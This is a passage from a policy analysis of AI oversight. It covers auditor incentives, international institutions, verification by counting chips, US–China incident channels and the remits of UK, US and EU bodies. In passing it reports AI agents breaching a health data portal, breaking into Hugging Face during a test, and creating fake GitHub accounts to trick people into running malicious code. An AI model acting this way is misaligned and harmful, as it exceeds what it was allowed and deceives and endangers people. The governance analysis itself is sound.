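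The FRONTIER Act has versions of all three problems. Developers would choose among competing auditors, each with its own methods, and the law would guarantee demand for those auditors' services. Competition improves a service in the ways the customer wants, and a developer in a hurry may want an easy audit. Auditors would also have very few potential customers. If five companies needed a licensed auditor, a firm that lost one of them would lose a fifth of the market.

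The auditors would also be very hard to sue. If an audited model caused a catastrophe, victims could win damages only by showing that the auditor's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Financial losses would not count, however large. Some protection makes sense, since few firms would audit a frontier company if one missed flaw could bankrupt them, but accountants audit banks with much less protection than this.

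The bill does have safeguards that the rating agencies lacked. A developer could not make the fee for a compliance audit depend on the result. Licensed auditors would report directly to the government, which could order another assessment to check their findings. Auditors would also have a good reason to document problems, because if a model turned out to be unsafe, its auditor could lose its licence unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

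The threat of losing a licence deters bad audits only if somebody notices them. Suppose an auditor overlooks a flaw that has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year. The auditor has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster and with a record that looks perfect. Government experts could catch the mistake by repeating some of the tests, but the government would then need its own skilled testers. Private auditors would reduce the number it needs, perhaps by a lot, but an underfunded US centre would struggle to supervise them.

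### A small group of donors

Evaluators that refuse company money depend on donors, and a few of these donors appear repeatedly. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, supports AVERI and is the main funder of Transformer, a news outlet that covers the AI bills closely. Fathom, which developed the licensing model, also gave money to AVERI. AVERI's director of US policy, Nat Purser, then praised the FRONTIER Act's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement quoted by Capitol Releases. Purser had criticised the June draft and still wanted changes, so there is no reason to doubt that the praise was sincere. But Congress should be careful about counting Fathom and AVERI as two independent supporters of the idea.

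Donors can have ties to AI companies too. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records a 2025 grant of $548,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with Jaan Tallinn as the source. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies METR assesses. METR's ban on company money doesn't cover such ties.

The grant probably has little influence on METR's work. Even if METR's 32 listed staff cost only $200,000 each, the grant would cover less than a tenth of the payroll, and METR lists many other donors. It also has a policy of disclosing conflicts of interest it can't remove. For the field as a whole, the greater danger is probably that a major donor loses interest and several organisations shrink at once, and some could close.

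### Pooled fees and assigned auditors

Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could use the money to hire auditors and decide which company each one examined. Auditors would then not need to please the companies they examined or raise money from donors. The June draft included some of what this would require. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the US centre could have charged fees to auditors and large developers, and paid its own technical experts more than normal federal salaries.

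A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that such a system can work. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

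The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how well random assignment would work alone. A chimney is also much easier to recheck than an AI model, since two competent auditors with the same instrument should get the same reading. And random assignment needs enough qualified firms to choose from, which AI doesn't have yet.

Winning political support for assigning auditors to AI companies may be harder. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain new securities, so that banks could no longer pick their own. The final law left the decision largely to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which never adopted the system. If Congress couldn't impose such a system on the rating agencies two years after the 2008 crash, AI companies could probably resist one too, at least until an auditor misses something serious.

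A common fund would also let METR, one of the most experienced evaluators, audit AI developers without having any of them as a client. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would hire its auditor directly, so METR would have to drop its rule against taking company money or not do the audits. With a common fund, the public body could pay METR instead.

But whoever controlled the fund could pressure the auditors, and the administration has already stopped the US centre from publishing its own assessments. Congress could reduce that risk by setting the levy in law and requiring auditors to publish their reports themselves.

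## The case for an international institution

Licensing auditors in Washington would give people in other countries only indirect protection. In 2026 Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. American decisions also affect people abroad. According to SecurityWeek, the Commerce Department's June order made Anthropic take two models offline for everyone, and the dispute fuelled European distrust of American dominance in AI.

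A strong argument for an international institution is that a country acting alone fears falling behind. Cross-border harm is a weaker argument because governments already deal with a lot of it through treaties and police cooperation, so it doesn't necessarily call for a new institution. Suppose the United States made its companies wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and China did not. With two generations of models a year, American companies would lose up to six months a year to their Chinese rivals. If both countries imposed the same wait, neither would fall behind, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying. President Trump has instead asked American companies not to slow down, to keep the country ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

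Most countries have no frontier AI developer to regulate and nobody who could test a frontier model. Iceland could ban a model it considered unsafe, but its market of about 400,000 people is too small for the threat of a ban to change how a company trains its models. For such countries, an international body may be the only way to get reliable test results or any influence over developers.

### The Finland–Norway call

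On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to adopt open safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region can get trusted evaluations. They also ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

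The call is cautiously worded. Testing isn't really mandatory if companies impose it on themselves, and UN members could explore an institution for years without creating one. As Hindustan Times (2026) points out, the call doesn't specify which thresholds would trigger action, and governments would still have to negotiate the details.

Twenty-two leaders signed, representing the European Commission and 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, although nearly all frontier developers are based in those four countries.

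The list remains open, but there is no clear sign that anyone has joined since the launch. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries the day after the launch. The extra country is probably Finland, whose president and prime minister both signed.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call. A day after the launch, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had been talking to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI.

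### The Paris declaration

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France convened about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many by video. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the resulting declaration, cites the Finland–Norway call as part of the groundwork. Fewer governments back it, but AI companies signed it too.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the signatories will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also promise better early warnings about serious incidents and will study whether this needs a dedicated international mechanism.

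Developers agreed to disclose known risks, help qualified outsiders test their models, and build in ways to shut the models down. Governments plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and will clarify who is liable when large-scale harm crosses a border.

France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed. All but France had already signed the Finland–Norway call, but 15 of the countries behind that call did not sign this time. Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. Four civil society groups also signed, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026).

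The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but neither the United States nor China signed. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan as an endorser, but the list from the Canadian prime minister's office does not include it. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Despite its legal powers over developers, the EU had no official representative at the meeting, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

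The declaration is voluntary, and the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in it but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. The signatories also set no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Two companies could therefore run the same test, get the same alarming result and reach opposite decisions about releasing the model. A public repository would still make it harder for the company that released its model to pretend that nobody had known about the result.

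### An inspectorate, a standards body or a laboratory

In a 2023 literature review, *International AI Institutions*, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos sorted the proposals into seven models. An institution could build scientific consensus, build political consensus, coordinate regulation, enforce restrictions, respond to emergencies, carry out joint research or share the benefits of AI. The UN's scientific panel already helps build scientific consensus. Most of the argument about a new body concerns enforcement, regulation and research.

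Støre compared the institution he has in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), A News reported. An AI inspectorate modelled on the IAEA would send its own staff into data centres and laboratories to check whether developers were keeping to agreed limits. It would have the most direct power of the three, and governments would have to give up the most to create it.

The International Civil Aviation Organization writes standards, and national regulators apply them to airlines. A country that doubts another country's regulator can refuse to let that country's airlines land. Shipping has a similar arrangement, in which port inspectors can detain unsafe foreign ships. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, adapts the aviation system to AI. An international body would certify national regulators, and members would refuse to buy AI products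 from a country without a certificate or to sell it advanced chips. This approach needs far fewer international inspectors than inspecting AI companies directly, but a model that anyone can download can enter a country without a border check.

Britain favours voluntary standards. The UK's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to develop good practice with industry and is not seeking to mandate requirements. Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

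The usual model for a joint laboratory is CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva, which European governments founded in 1954 because none could afford to compete alone with the United States. Yoshua Bengio and researchers from seven institutions have proposed something similar for advanced AI. Their plan would pool computing infrastructure, data and talent, partly to protect members' sovereignty and competitiveness (Paris Peace Forum, 2025).

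The laboratory could start without American or Chinese consent. But if it built frontier models, it would add another competitor to the race. If it did only safety research, it could publish everything, as CERN does, but no company would have to use the results.

### What inspectors could count

Nuclear inspectors have something physical to measure. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal the stores, install cameras and look for anything missing from the accounts. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, a lump of metal about the size of a large orange, as roughly enough for a bomb.

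For AI, the nearest equivalent is the specialised chips used for training. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out how inspectors might monitor them. Inspectors would track sales to learn who owned the chips. The chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors could then repeat a short part of the training and check whether it produced the same snapshots.

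A rough calculation suggests that inspecting a small sample of a country's chips could reveal a large training run. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of that size would take 30,000 of them about three months. If a country had a million such chips and inspectors examined 100 at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been used in the run. A data centre with 30,000 of these chips would also be hard to hide because it uses tens of megawatts of power.

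But the amount of computing needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. If it halved every year, the same model would need only 3,750 chips after three years, and 100 random checks would have about a 31% chance of catching the run. Inspectors could check more chips and lower the threshold, but they would then have to examine many more ordinary businesses. They would also have to know about all million chips, and any smuggled ones would be missing from the sample.

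Counting chips also does little about a model that already exists. Unlike plutonium, it can be copied, and thieves would need only a few hard drives. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and an inspector who had approved the training run could easily have missed the problem. To find out whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, inspectors would need to test the model itself, probably inside a company that guarded its secrets closely. American and Chinese officials would each worry that the other country's inspectors would learn how to build a better model.

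The nuclear bargain would also be a poor template for AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept full inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers don't have to. A direct copy would send inspectors to countries such as Kenya and Iceland but leave most American and Chinese laboratories uninspected.

### Decades to gain force

Even with the great powers on board, most international bodies took a long time to gain real powers to check on their members.

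| Body | Founding agreement | In force | Wider powers to check on members |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | 1956 | 1957 | Full inspections of declared material from the early 1970s; a protocol to help find undeclared activity in 1997 |
| International Civil Aviation Organization | 1944 | 1947 | Compulsory audits of national regulators from 1999 |
| International Maritime Organization | 1948 | 1958 | Compulsory audits of members from 2016 |
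| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | 1993 | 1997 | Inspections from 1997 |

The IAEA got its 1997 protocol after inspectors discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The chemical weapons body could start inspections much sooner because its founding treaty provided for them, but negotiating that treaty had taken more than a decade. Even if an AI treaty took only four years from signature to first inspection, many new generations of models would appear before that inspection.

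An international body can survive without some important countries. France and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, more than two decades after it took effect, but the United States and the Soviet Union, which held nearly all the nuclear weapons, had been members from the beginning. The United States and China hold a similar position in AI, and an inspectorate would have very little to inspect without them.

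### The channel between Washington and Beijing

At the first talks between the US and China on AI risk, held in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said China tends to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Even so, in November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

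Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, revived the talks in 2026. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither had said which incidents would count. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used "AI" throughout.

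Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents to them, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to the channel. The United States has no general federal reporting requirement of this kind, so Washington might have had little to pass on in the days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, unless the company had told officials privately.

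On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the warning channel was working yet.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported more generally that Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how anyone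 would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. He may be right about limits on development, which would require each side to trust the other or inspect it. A warning channel needs much less trust. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, both governments would want Beijing to know quickly that it wasn't an attack.

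### A coalition without the two leaders

Supporters of a smaller coalition reply that its members could still test models, pool the results and warn each other about incidents. A country with no testers could at least look up how a model had performed before letting its hospitals use it. OpenAI and Anthropic promised in Paris to help with independent testing, although the US government did not sign.

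The coalition also has some economic power. The European Commission can fine developers wherever their headquarters are. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The Dutch government already restricts ASML's exports to China, but it would be very unlikely to use them to pressure the United States, its most powerful ally.

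American companies can keep their promises to the coalition only as far as their own government allows. The White House could ask them to withhold new models from any joint testing programme set up under the Paris declaration, as it did with the UK institute.

People sometimes cite the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines as a model for acting without the great powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet production and trade fell sharply. But each member could make its territory safer by destroying its own mines, whereas most members of an AI coalition have no frontier models to restrain. The treaty also weakened when members felt threatened by a non-member. Finland left in January 2026 because of Russia. Estonia and Latvia, which also signed the AI call, had left shortly before.

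A coalition may be most useful for preparing agreements that the great powers aren't ready to accept. In 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on how countries should warn each other about a release of radiation. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until after Swedish monitors detected the fallout. Negotiators based a binding convention on the guidelines, and governments, including the Soviet and American ones, adopted it five months after the accident.

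## Which AI risks have no body responsible for them

A government can warn other countries about an AI incident only if one of its own bodies hears about it. The UK, the US and the EU each have a body that works on most kinds of AI risk, but often it can only study them. In the table, "legal duty" means companies must by law limit the harm when they build AI, use it or distribute its output, and a public body can enforce this. "Voluntary work" means a public body studies or tests for the risk, but companies don't have to cooperate or change anything. The US column covers only federal bodies.

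| Risk | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks using AI | Voluntary work (UK institute, National Cyber Security Centre) | Voluntary work (US centre) | Legal duty (EU AI Office) |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Voluntary work (UK institute) | Voluntary work (US centre) | Legal duty (EU AI Office) |
| Loss of control | Voluntary work (UK institute) | Voluntary work (Super Intelligence Force) | Legal duty (EU AI Office) |
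| Discrimination | Legal duty (Equality and Human Rights Commission) | Legal duty, with little enforcement (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and others) | Legal duty (national authorities) |
| False information in politics | Legal duty, for illegal content (Ofcom) | Nothing | Legal duty (European Commission) |
| Lost jobs | Voluntary work (AI Economics Institute) | Voluntary work (Labor Department) | Voluntary work (research agencies) |
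| Concentrated power | Legal duty, for market power (Competition and Markets Authority) | Legal duty, for market power (Federal Trade Commission, Justice Department) | Legal duty, for market power (European Commission) |

Only one of the 21 cells is marked "nothing". A longer list of risks would produce more such cells, and several of the other entries are debatable.

### The contested cells

Hacking is a crime in all three places, and British hospitals and utilities must protect their networks whoever attacks them. The British and American cells for cyberattacks are still marked "voluntary work" because neither rule obliges an AI company to find out whether its model can break into a hospital. American arrangements for sharing information are also shaky. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that officials were still discussing in November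 how to get critical industries to report AI-powered attacks, and that the law supporting cyber information sharing was due to expire in December.

If California were in this table, its entries would be closer to the EU's than to the US federal government's. Since January 2026 it has required the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and to report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. Most leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California.

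The federal cell for loss of control is the weakest of those marked "voluntary work". The US centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as misuse by hostile groups, so the cell depends mostly on a task force that has yet to report. Britain has a little more coverage, and the UK institute studies loss of control. The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* reports that the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, said in October 2025 that it too had to consider AI systems that might evade human control.

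Criminal law doesn't fill this gap well, because hacking offences usually require a person who meant to break in. In August the UK institute disclosed that an agent in one of its tests had created fake accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and messaged real people to get them to run malicious code. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures* suggests that the most immediate legal problem in such a case may be a breach of the website's terms of use.

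The EU imposes firmer legal duties. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice lists four that they must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Lawyers disagree about how far these duties cover models that a company is still testing.

For discrimination by AI, the problem in the United States is enforcement. An employer can be liable if its hiring software rejects far more women than men without a good reason, even if nobody intended it. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. Most discrimination by AI takes this form, since few companies instruct a program to reject women. Rejected applicants can still sue, but they have to find out what the software did and pay a lawyer. The EU's AI Act adds specific duties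 for hiring software, but they don't apply yet.

The cell is empty partly because the US Constitution protects most false political speech. The government could still track foreign influence campaigns, but in 2025 the Trump administration closed the FBI task force and the State Department office that did so. Ofcom, the British media regulator, can act against foreign interference and other illegal content, but not against every false claim about a candidate.

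Competition authorities can block a merger or punish a company for abusing its dominance, but none is responsible for assessing whether a company whose model is much better than its rivals' has too much political influence. As for jobs, employers in all three places must give notice of large layoffs, but the law treats a layoff caused by AI like any other.

### What the documents cover

Another way to look for gaps is to check which risks policy documents address. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 prominent documents, including the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and several AI companies' safety frameworks, on 29 risks. A document got 0 for ignoring a risk, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions backed by measures such as audits or penalties.

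Franklin sorted the risks into eight categories, and the average score was 0.64. Alignment and control had the best coverage, but averaged only 1.04, barely more than a mention. Effects on people and society averaged 0.35 and economic risks 0.30. Of the 168 pairs of a document and a category, 58% scored 0 and about 2% (three or four pairs) scored 3.

Company frameworks scored higher than the law on some of the most serious dangers. Anthropic's scored 2.3 on alignment and control, against 1.3 for the EU AI Act, and 2.3 on security and conflict, against 0.5. But on economic risks, Anthropic's framework scored 0.3 and Google DeepMind's scored 0. Franklin argues that this is because companies write detailed rules about dangers that could interfere with selling their products, but have little reason to write rules about market concentration or lost jobs.

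These figures contain a mistake. Franklin writes that no company framework scored 3 on any individual risk, but then none could average more than 2. The comparison with the AI Act is also less damning than it looks, because Anthropic's framework is voluntary. Much of the detail in the European rules is in the code of practice, so a score for the Act alone would understate what the rules require.

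The averages are an even worse guide to whether anyone is responsible for a risk. Suppose one law scored 3 for dealing fully with a risk and the other 20 documents scored 0 for ignoring it. The average would be about 0.14, yet the people under that law would be well protected. Adding ten vague declarations would lower the average without reducing that protection. Franklin also chose documents for their relevance to frontier AI, which excludes most general laws, including those against discrimination.

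*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger collection, 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. An AI model recorded which of 24 risks each document mentioned and whether the document described detailed measures against them. The table gives some of the results.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
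|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | 332 | 73 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentrated power | 21 | 1 |
| Interactions between AI agents | 9 | 1 |
| Welfare of AI systems | 0 | 0 |

Discrimination appears in more than twice as many documents as AI pursuing its own goals, the category closest to loss of control. This suggests that catastrophic risks have not pushed present harms off the agenda. But the collection includes bills that never became law, so a discrimination bill that died in committee in 2022 is counted even though it protects no one.

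The study also leaves out most general law. Experts rated finance as extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet finance appeared in fewer than 30% of the documents on any broad group of risks. Hung and colleagues note that banks already face heavy regulation, so the low coverage suggests where to look for a gap but doesn't prove there is one.

The study is part of a wider MIT project that has mapped more than 1,000 documents from around the world, though most are American. The wider map gives a similar picture, with security near the top and interactions between agents near the bottom. One of its top results, "governance failure", is unreliable because the AI model misunderstood that category, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*.

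Lists of AI's risks are less lopsided. MIT researchers reviewed existing lists in 2024 and found that 76% included failures of AI systems and 73% included social, economic or environmental harm, according to FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance*. These categories don't exactly match those in the table, but American policy documents plainly cover AI's effects on work less than these lists do.

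### From safety to security

The safety institutes have narrowed their focus too. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* explains that safety means preventing harm in general, while security usually implies an attacker. The UK institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in February 2025, when the government said the institute would not focus on bias, and it gained a team on criminal misuse. That June the American institute dropped "safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

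Oduro (2025) writes in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that the American change began much earlier. Oduro works for Data & Society, which researches the social effects of technology, and attended the November 2023 workshop that helped set up the American institute. The organisers proposed a working group on society and technology. Oduro asked for every group to address concerns such as discrimination, but the proposed group instead became one on safety and security. By 2025 the centre's tasks included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

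A body that looks for attackers can miss serious harm that no attacker caused. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It accurately predicted patients' future medical costs, so someone who tested only those predictions would have found nothing wrong. But hospitals and insurers had been spending less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from about 18% to 47%.

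The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) argues that an AI system's safety depends on where people use it and how they respond to it, so a test of GPT-4 reveals little about the safety of an app built on it. Its researchers spoke to dozens of specialists and concluded that existing tests were particularly bad at detecting effects on minorities, and that companies preferred to test for problems that might embarrass them, which aren't always the most damaging. The researchers wanted the UK's AI Safety Institute to join sector regulators in testing actual products, with a legal right to see models and their training data and the power to block unsafe releases. Nine months later, the government narrowed the AI Safety Institute's remit.

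A security remit may not even be good for security. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, was worried about the UK institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. In the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could make military AI look safe before it was ready. Testing alone wouldn't be enough to address discrimination either, a point Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made about outside testers in general.

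Supporters of a narrow remit reply that a small institute can't do all this and would make enemies by trying. Hyperdimensional called the Biden administration's definition of AI safety "hopelessly broad" because it ran from bias to human extinction, which made effective policy impossible to carry out and turned safety into a partisan subject. The American institute was vulnerable in early 2025, when nearly all its staff were on probation and a government memo suggested agencies consider dismissing probationary employees. Hyperdimensional defended it partly because it had stayed out of the argument about "woke" AI.

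The institute survived with the same budget and a new name. Its narrow focus probably helped, although nobody can know what would have happened to a broader institute. But that focus didn't protect the centre from later interference by the White House. So a narrow remit can keep a body open without making it independent, and defenders of a narrow remit sometimes confuse survival with independence.

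In Britain, the Equality and Human Rights Commission has some responsibility for discrimination by AI, since it can enforce the law against an employer that uses biased software. But its budget for every kind of discrimination was about £17 million in 2023/24, less than a third of what the UK's AI Security Institute gets to study AI. The institute also does some work on how AI affects ordinary people. In June 2026 it published a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. AI's effect on work is a better example of a neglected subject, since no British body had the job of tracking it until 2026.

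### Britain's specialist units

In March 2026 the British government announced an institute to monitor AI's effects on jobs and productivity, according to LBC's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to ‘come to the UK’*. The AI Economics Institute, chaired by the Nobel prize-winning economist Simon Johnson, aims to combine information from companies with tax records to see which jobs are disappearing and what skills the people who held them have. Neither source is enough alone, since AI companies know how people use their products but not what happens to those people's wages. Johnson says AI companies haven't refused a request for data so far, according to HeadTopics' *UK AI Economics Institute Links Corporate Data with Tax Records*.

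In October HM Treasury promised £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs and how Britain should prepare. This is an improvement, but the institute will mainly measure the problem. If it found that AI had halved the number of trainee accountants, other parts of government would have to decide what to do for people who had planned to become accountants.

Two more bodies followed the same month. One, the AI Biosecurity Lab, will be an independent nonprofit with £100 million of public money. The announcement, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, describes work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. That would help whether an outbreak came from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or an animal. It won't stop a chatbot from giving someone a recipe for anthrax, so testing for this remains the job of the UK institute, which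 still needs the companies' permission. The lab will also depend on AI companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic are supplying much of its computing.

The National Agentic Security Unit is closer to an emergency service. Its job is to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue, and the Budget gave it £40 million, according to Professional Security. Earlier in October, the government admitted that such incidents could develop faster than existing arrangements were designed for (Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*). Ministers were also considering how to get companies to report incidents and near misses, and whether to strengthen a cybersecurity bill. Those decisions may matter more than the £40 million, because without a legal right to see an agent's logs, the unit would have to ask for them from the company whose agent caused the incident.

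Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees a British strategy of setting up institutions outside existing departments to research and monitor different aspects of AI. These institutions can start quickly and hire specialists, but ministers have mostly created them by announcing funding, which doesn't give them power over anyone.

### How the EU's laws divide the work

The EU began with laws instead of institutes. Its rules on AI models became enforceable in August, which made Brussels the world's top AI regulator, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). The AI Act is only one of several laws involved, and the body in charge depends on what an AI system is doing.

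Suppose someone uses AI to make a fake video of a candidate confessing to a crime. The AI Act requires the company behind the video generator to mark its output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, covers how the video spreads. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their global turnover. Data protection authorities may also be able to act, because the video shows a real person.

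The two main laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, overlap when a large platform builds an AI model into its own service. According to the AI Act's preamble, a platform that manages risks properly under the Digital Services Act should normally count as meeting the corresponding duties for the model, which saves the company from doing the same assessment twice. There is an exception for serious risks that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover, but it only helps if someone notices those risks. A platform's staff might carefully assess how the model affects elections without considering whether it could help someone design a pathogen.

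There are also gaps between the laws. The person who made the fake video could remove its marking and send it to private groups on a messaging app, where the platform rules barely apply. The video could reach thousands of voters before anyone outside those groups saw it. The police might have a case under national law, but neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act would do much to stop it from spreading.

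One directorate of the European Commission contains the EU AI Office and also enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, which should make it easier to settle who handles what. National authorities oversee most other uses of AI, so a company selling hiring software in all 27 EU countries could deal with a different regulator in each.

### Whether narrow bodies add up

No single body in any of the three places covers all seven risks in the first table. That would matter less if the narrow bodies together covered everything, as they do for medicine, food and aircraft. Those agencies rarely argue about which of them is responsible, because the products they regulate are easy to tell apart.

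AI incidents are harder to assign to one body. For example, an AI agent at a British hospital might start changing patients' prescriptions. The National Cyber Security Centre would be responsible if a hacker was behind it, and the new agentic unit would be responsible if the agent was acting by itself. The medicines regulator would have a role if the software counted as a medical device, and the data protection regulator would have one because of the patient records. The UK institute might be the only body that had tested the model. For the first few hours nobody might know the cause, and each body could reasonably assume that another was in charge.

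Five bodies form ten pairs, and each pair needs some agreement about what information to share and when. A sixth body adds five more pairs. Governments can deal with this by naming one body to lead until the cause is clear, as they do for some other emergencies, but setting up more units doesn't establish which one leads.

Narrow bodies also tend to be set up after the problem they deal with has appeared. Britain funded its agentic unit only once agents had broken into real organisations. Much less attention has gone to the harm that large numbers of interacting agents could cause, even if each one worked as intended. The UK institute's resilience programme covers one version of this, in financial markets. Only one of the 684 US federal documents described detailed measures against it.

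## Whether any body can see AI risks coming

Britain might have had its agentic security unit before the first break-in if somebody had warned ministers early enough and they had acted. Looking ahead means thinking of a possible risk, judging how likely it is and how soon it could arrive, and getting someone to prepare.

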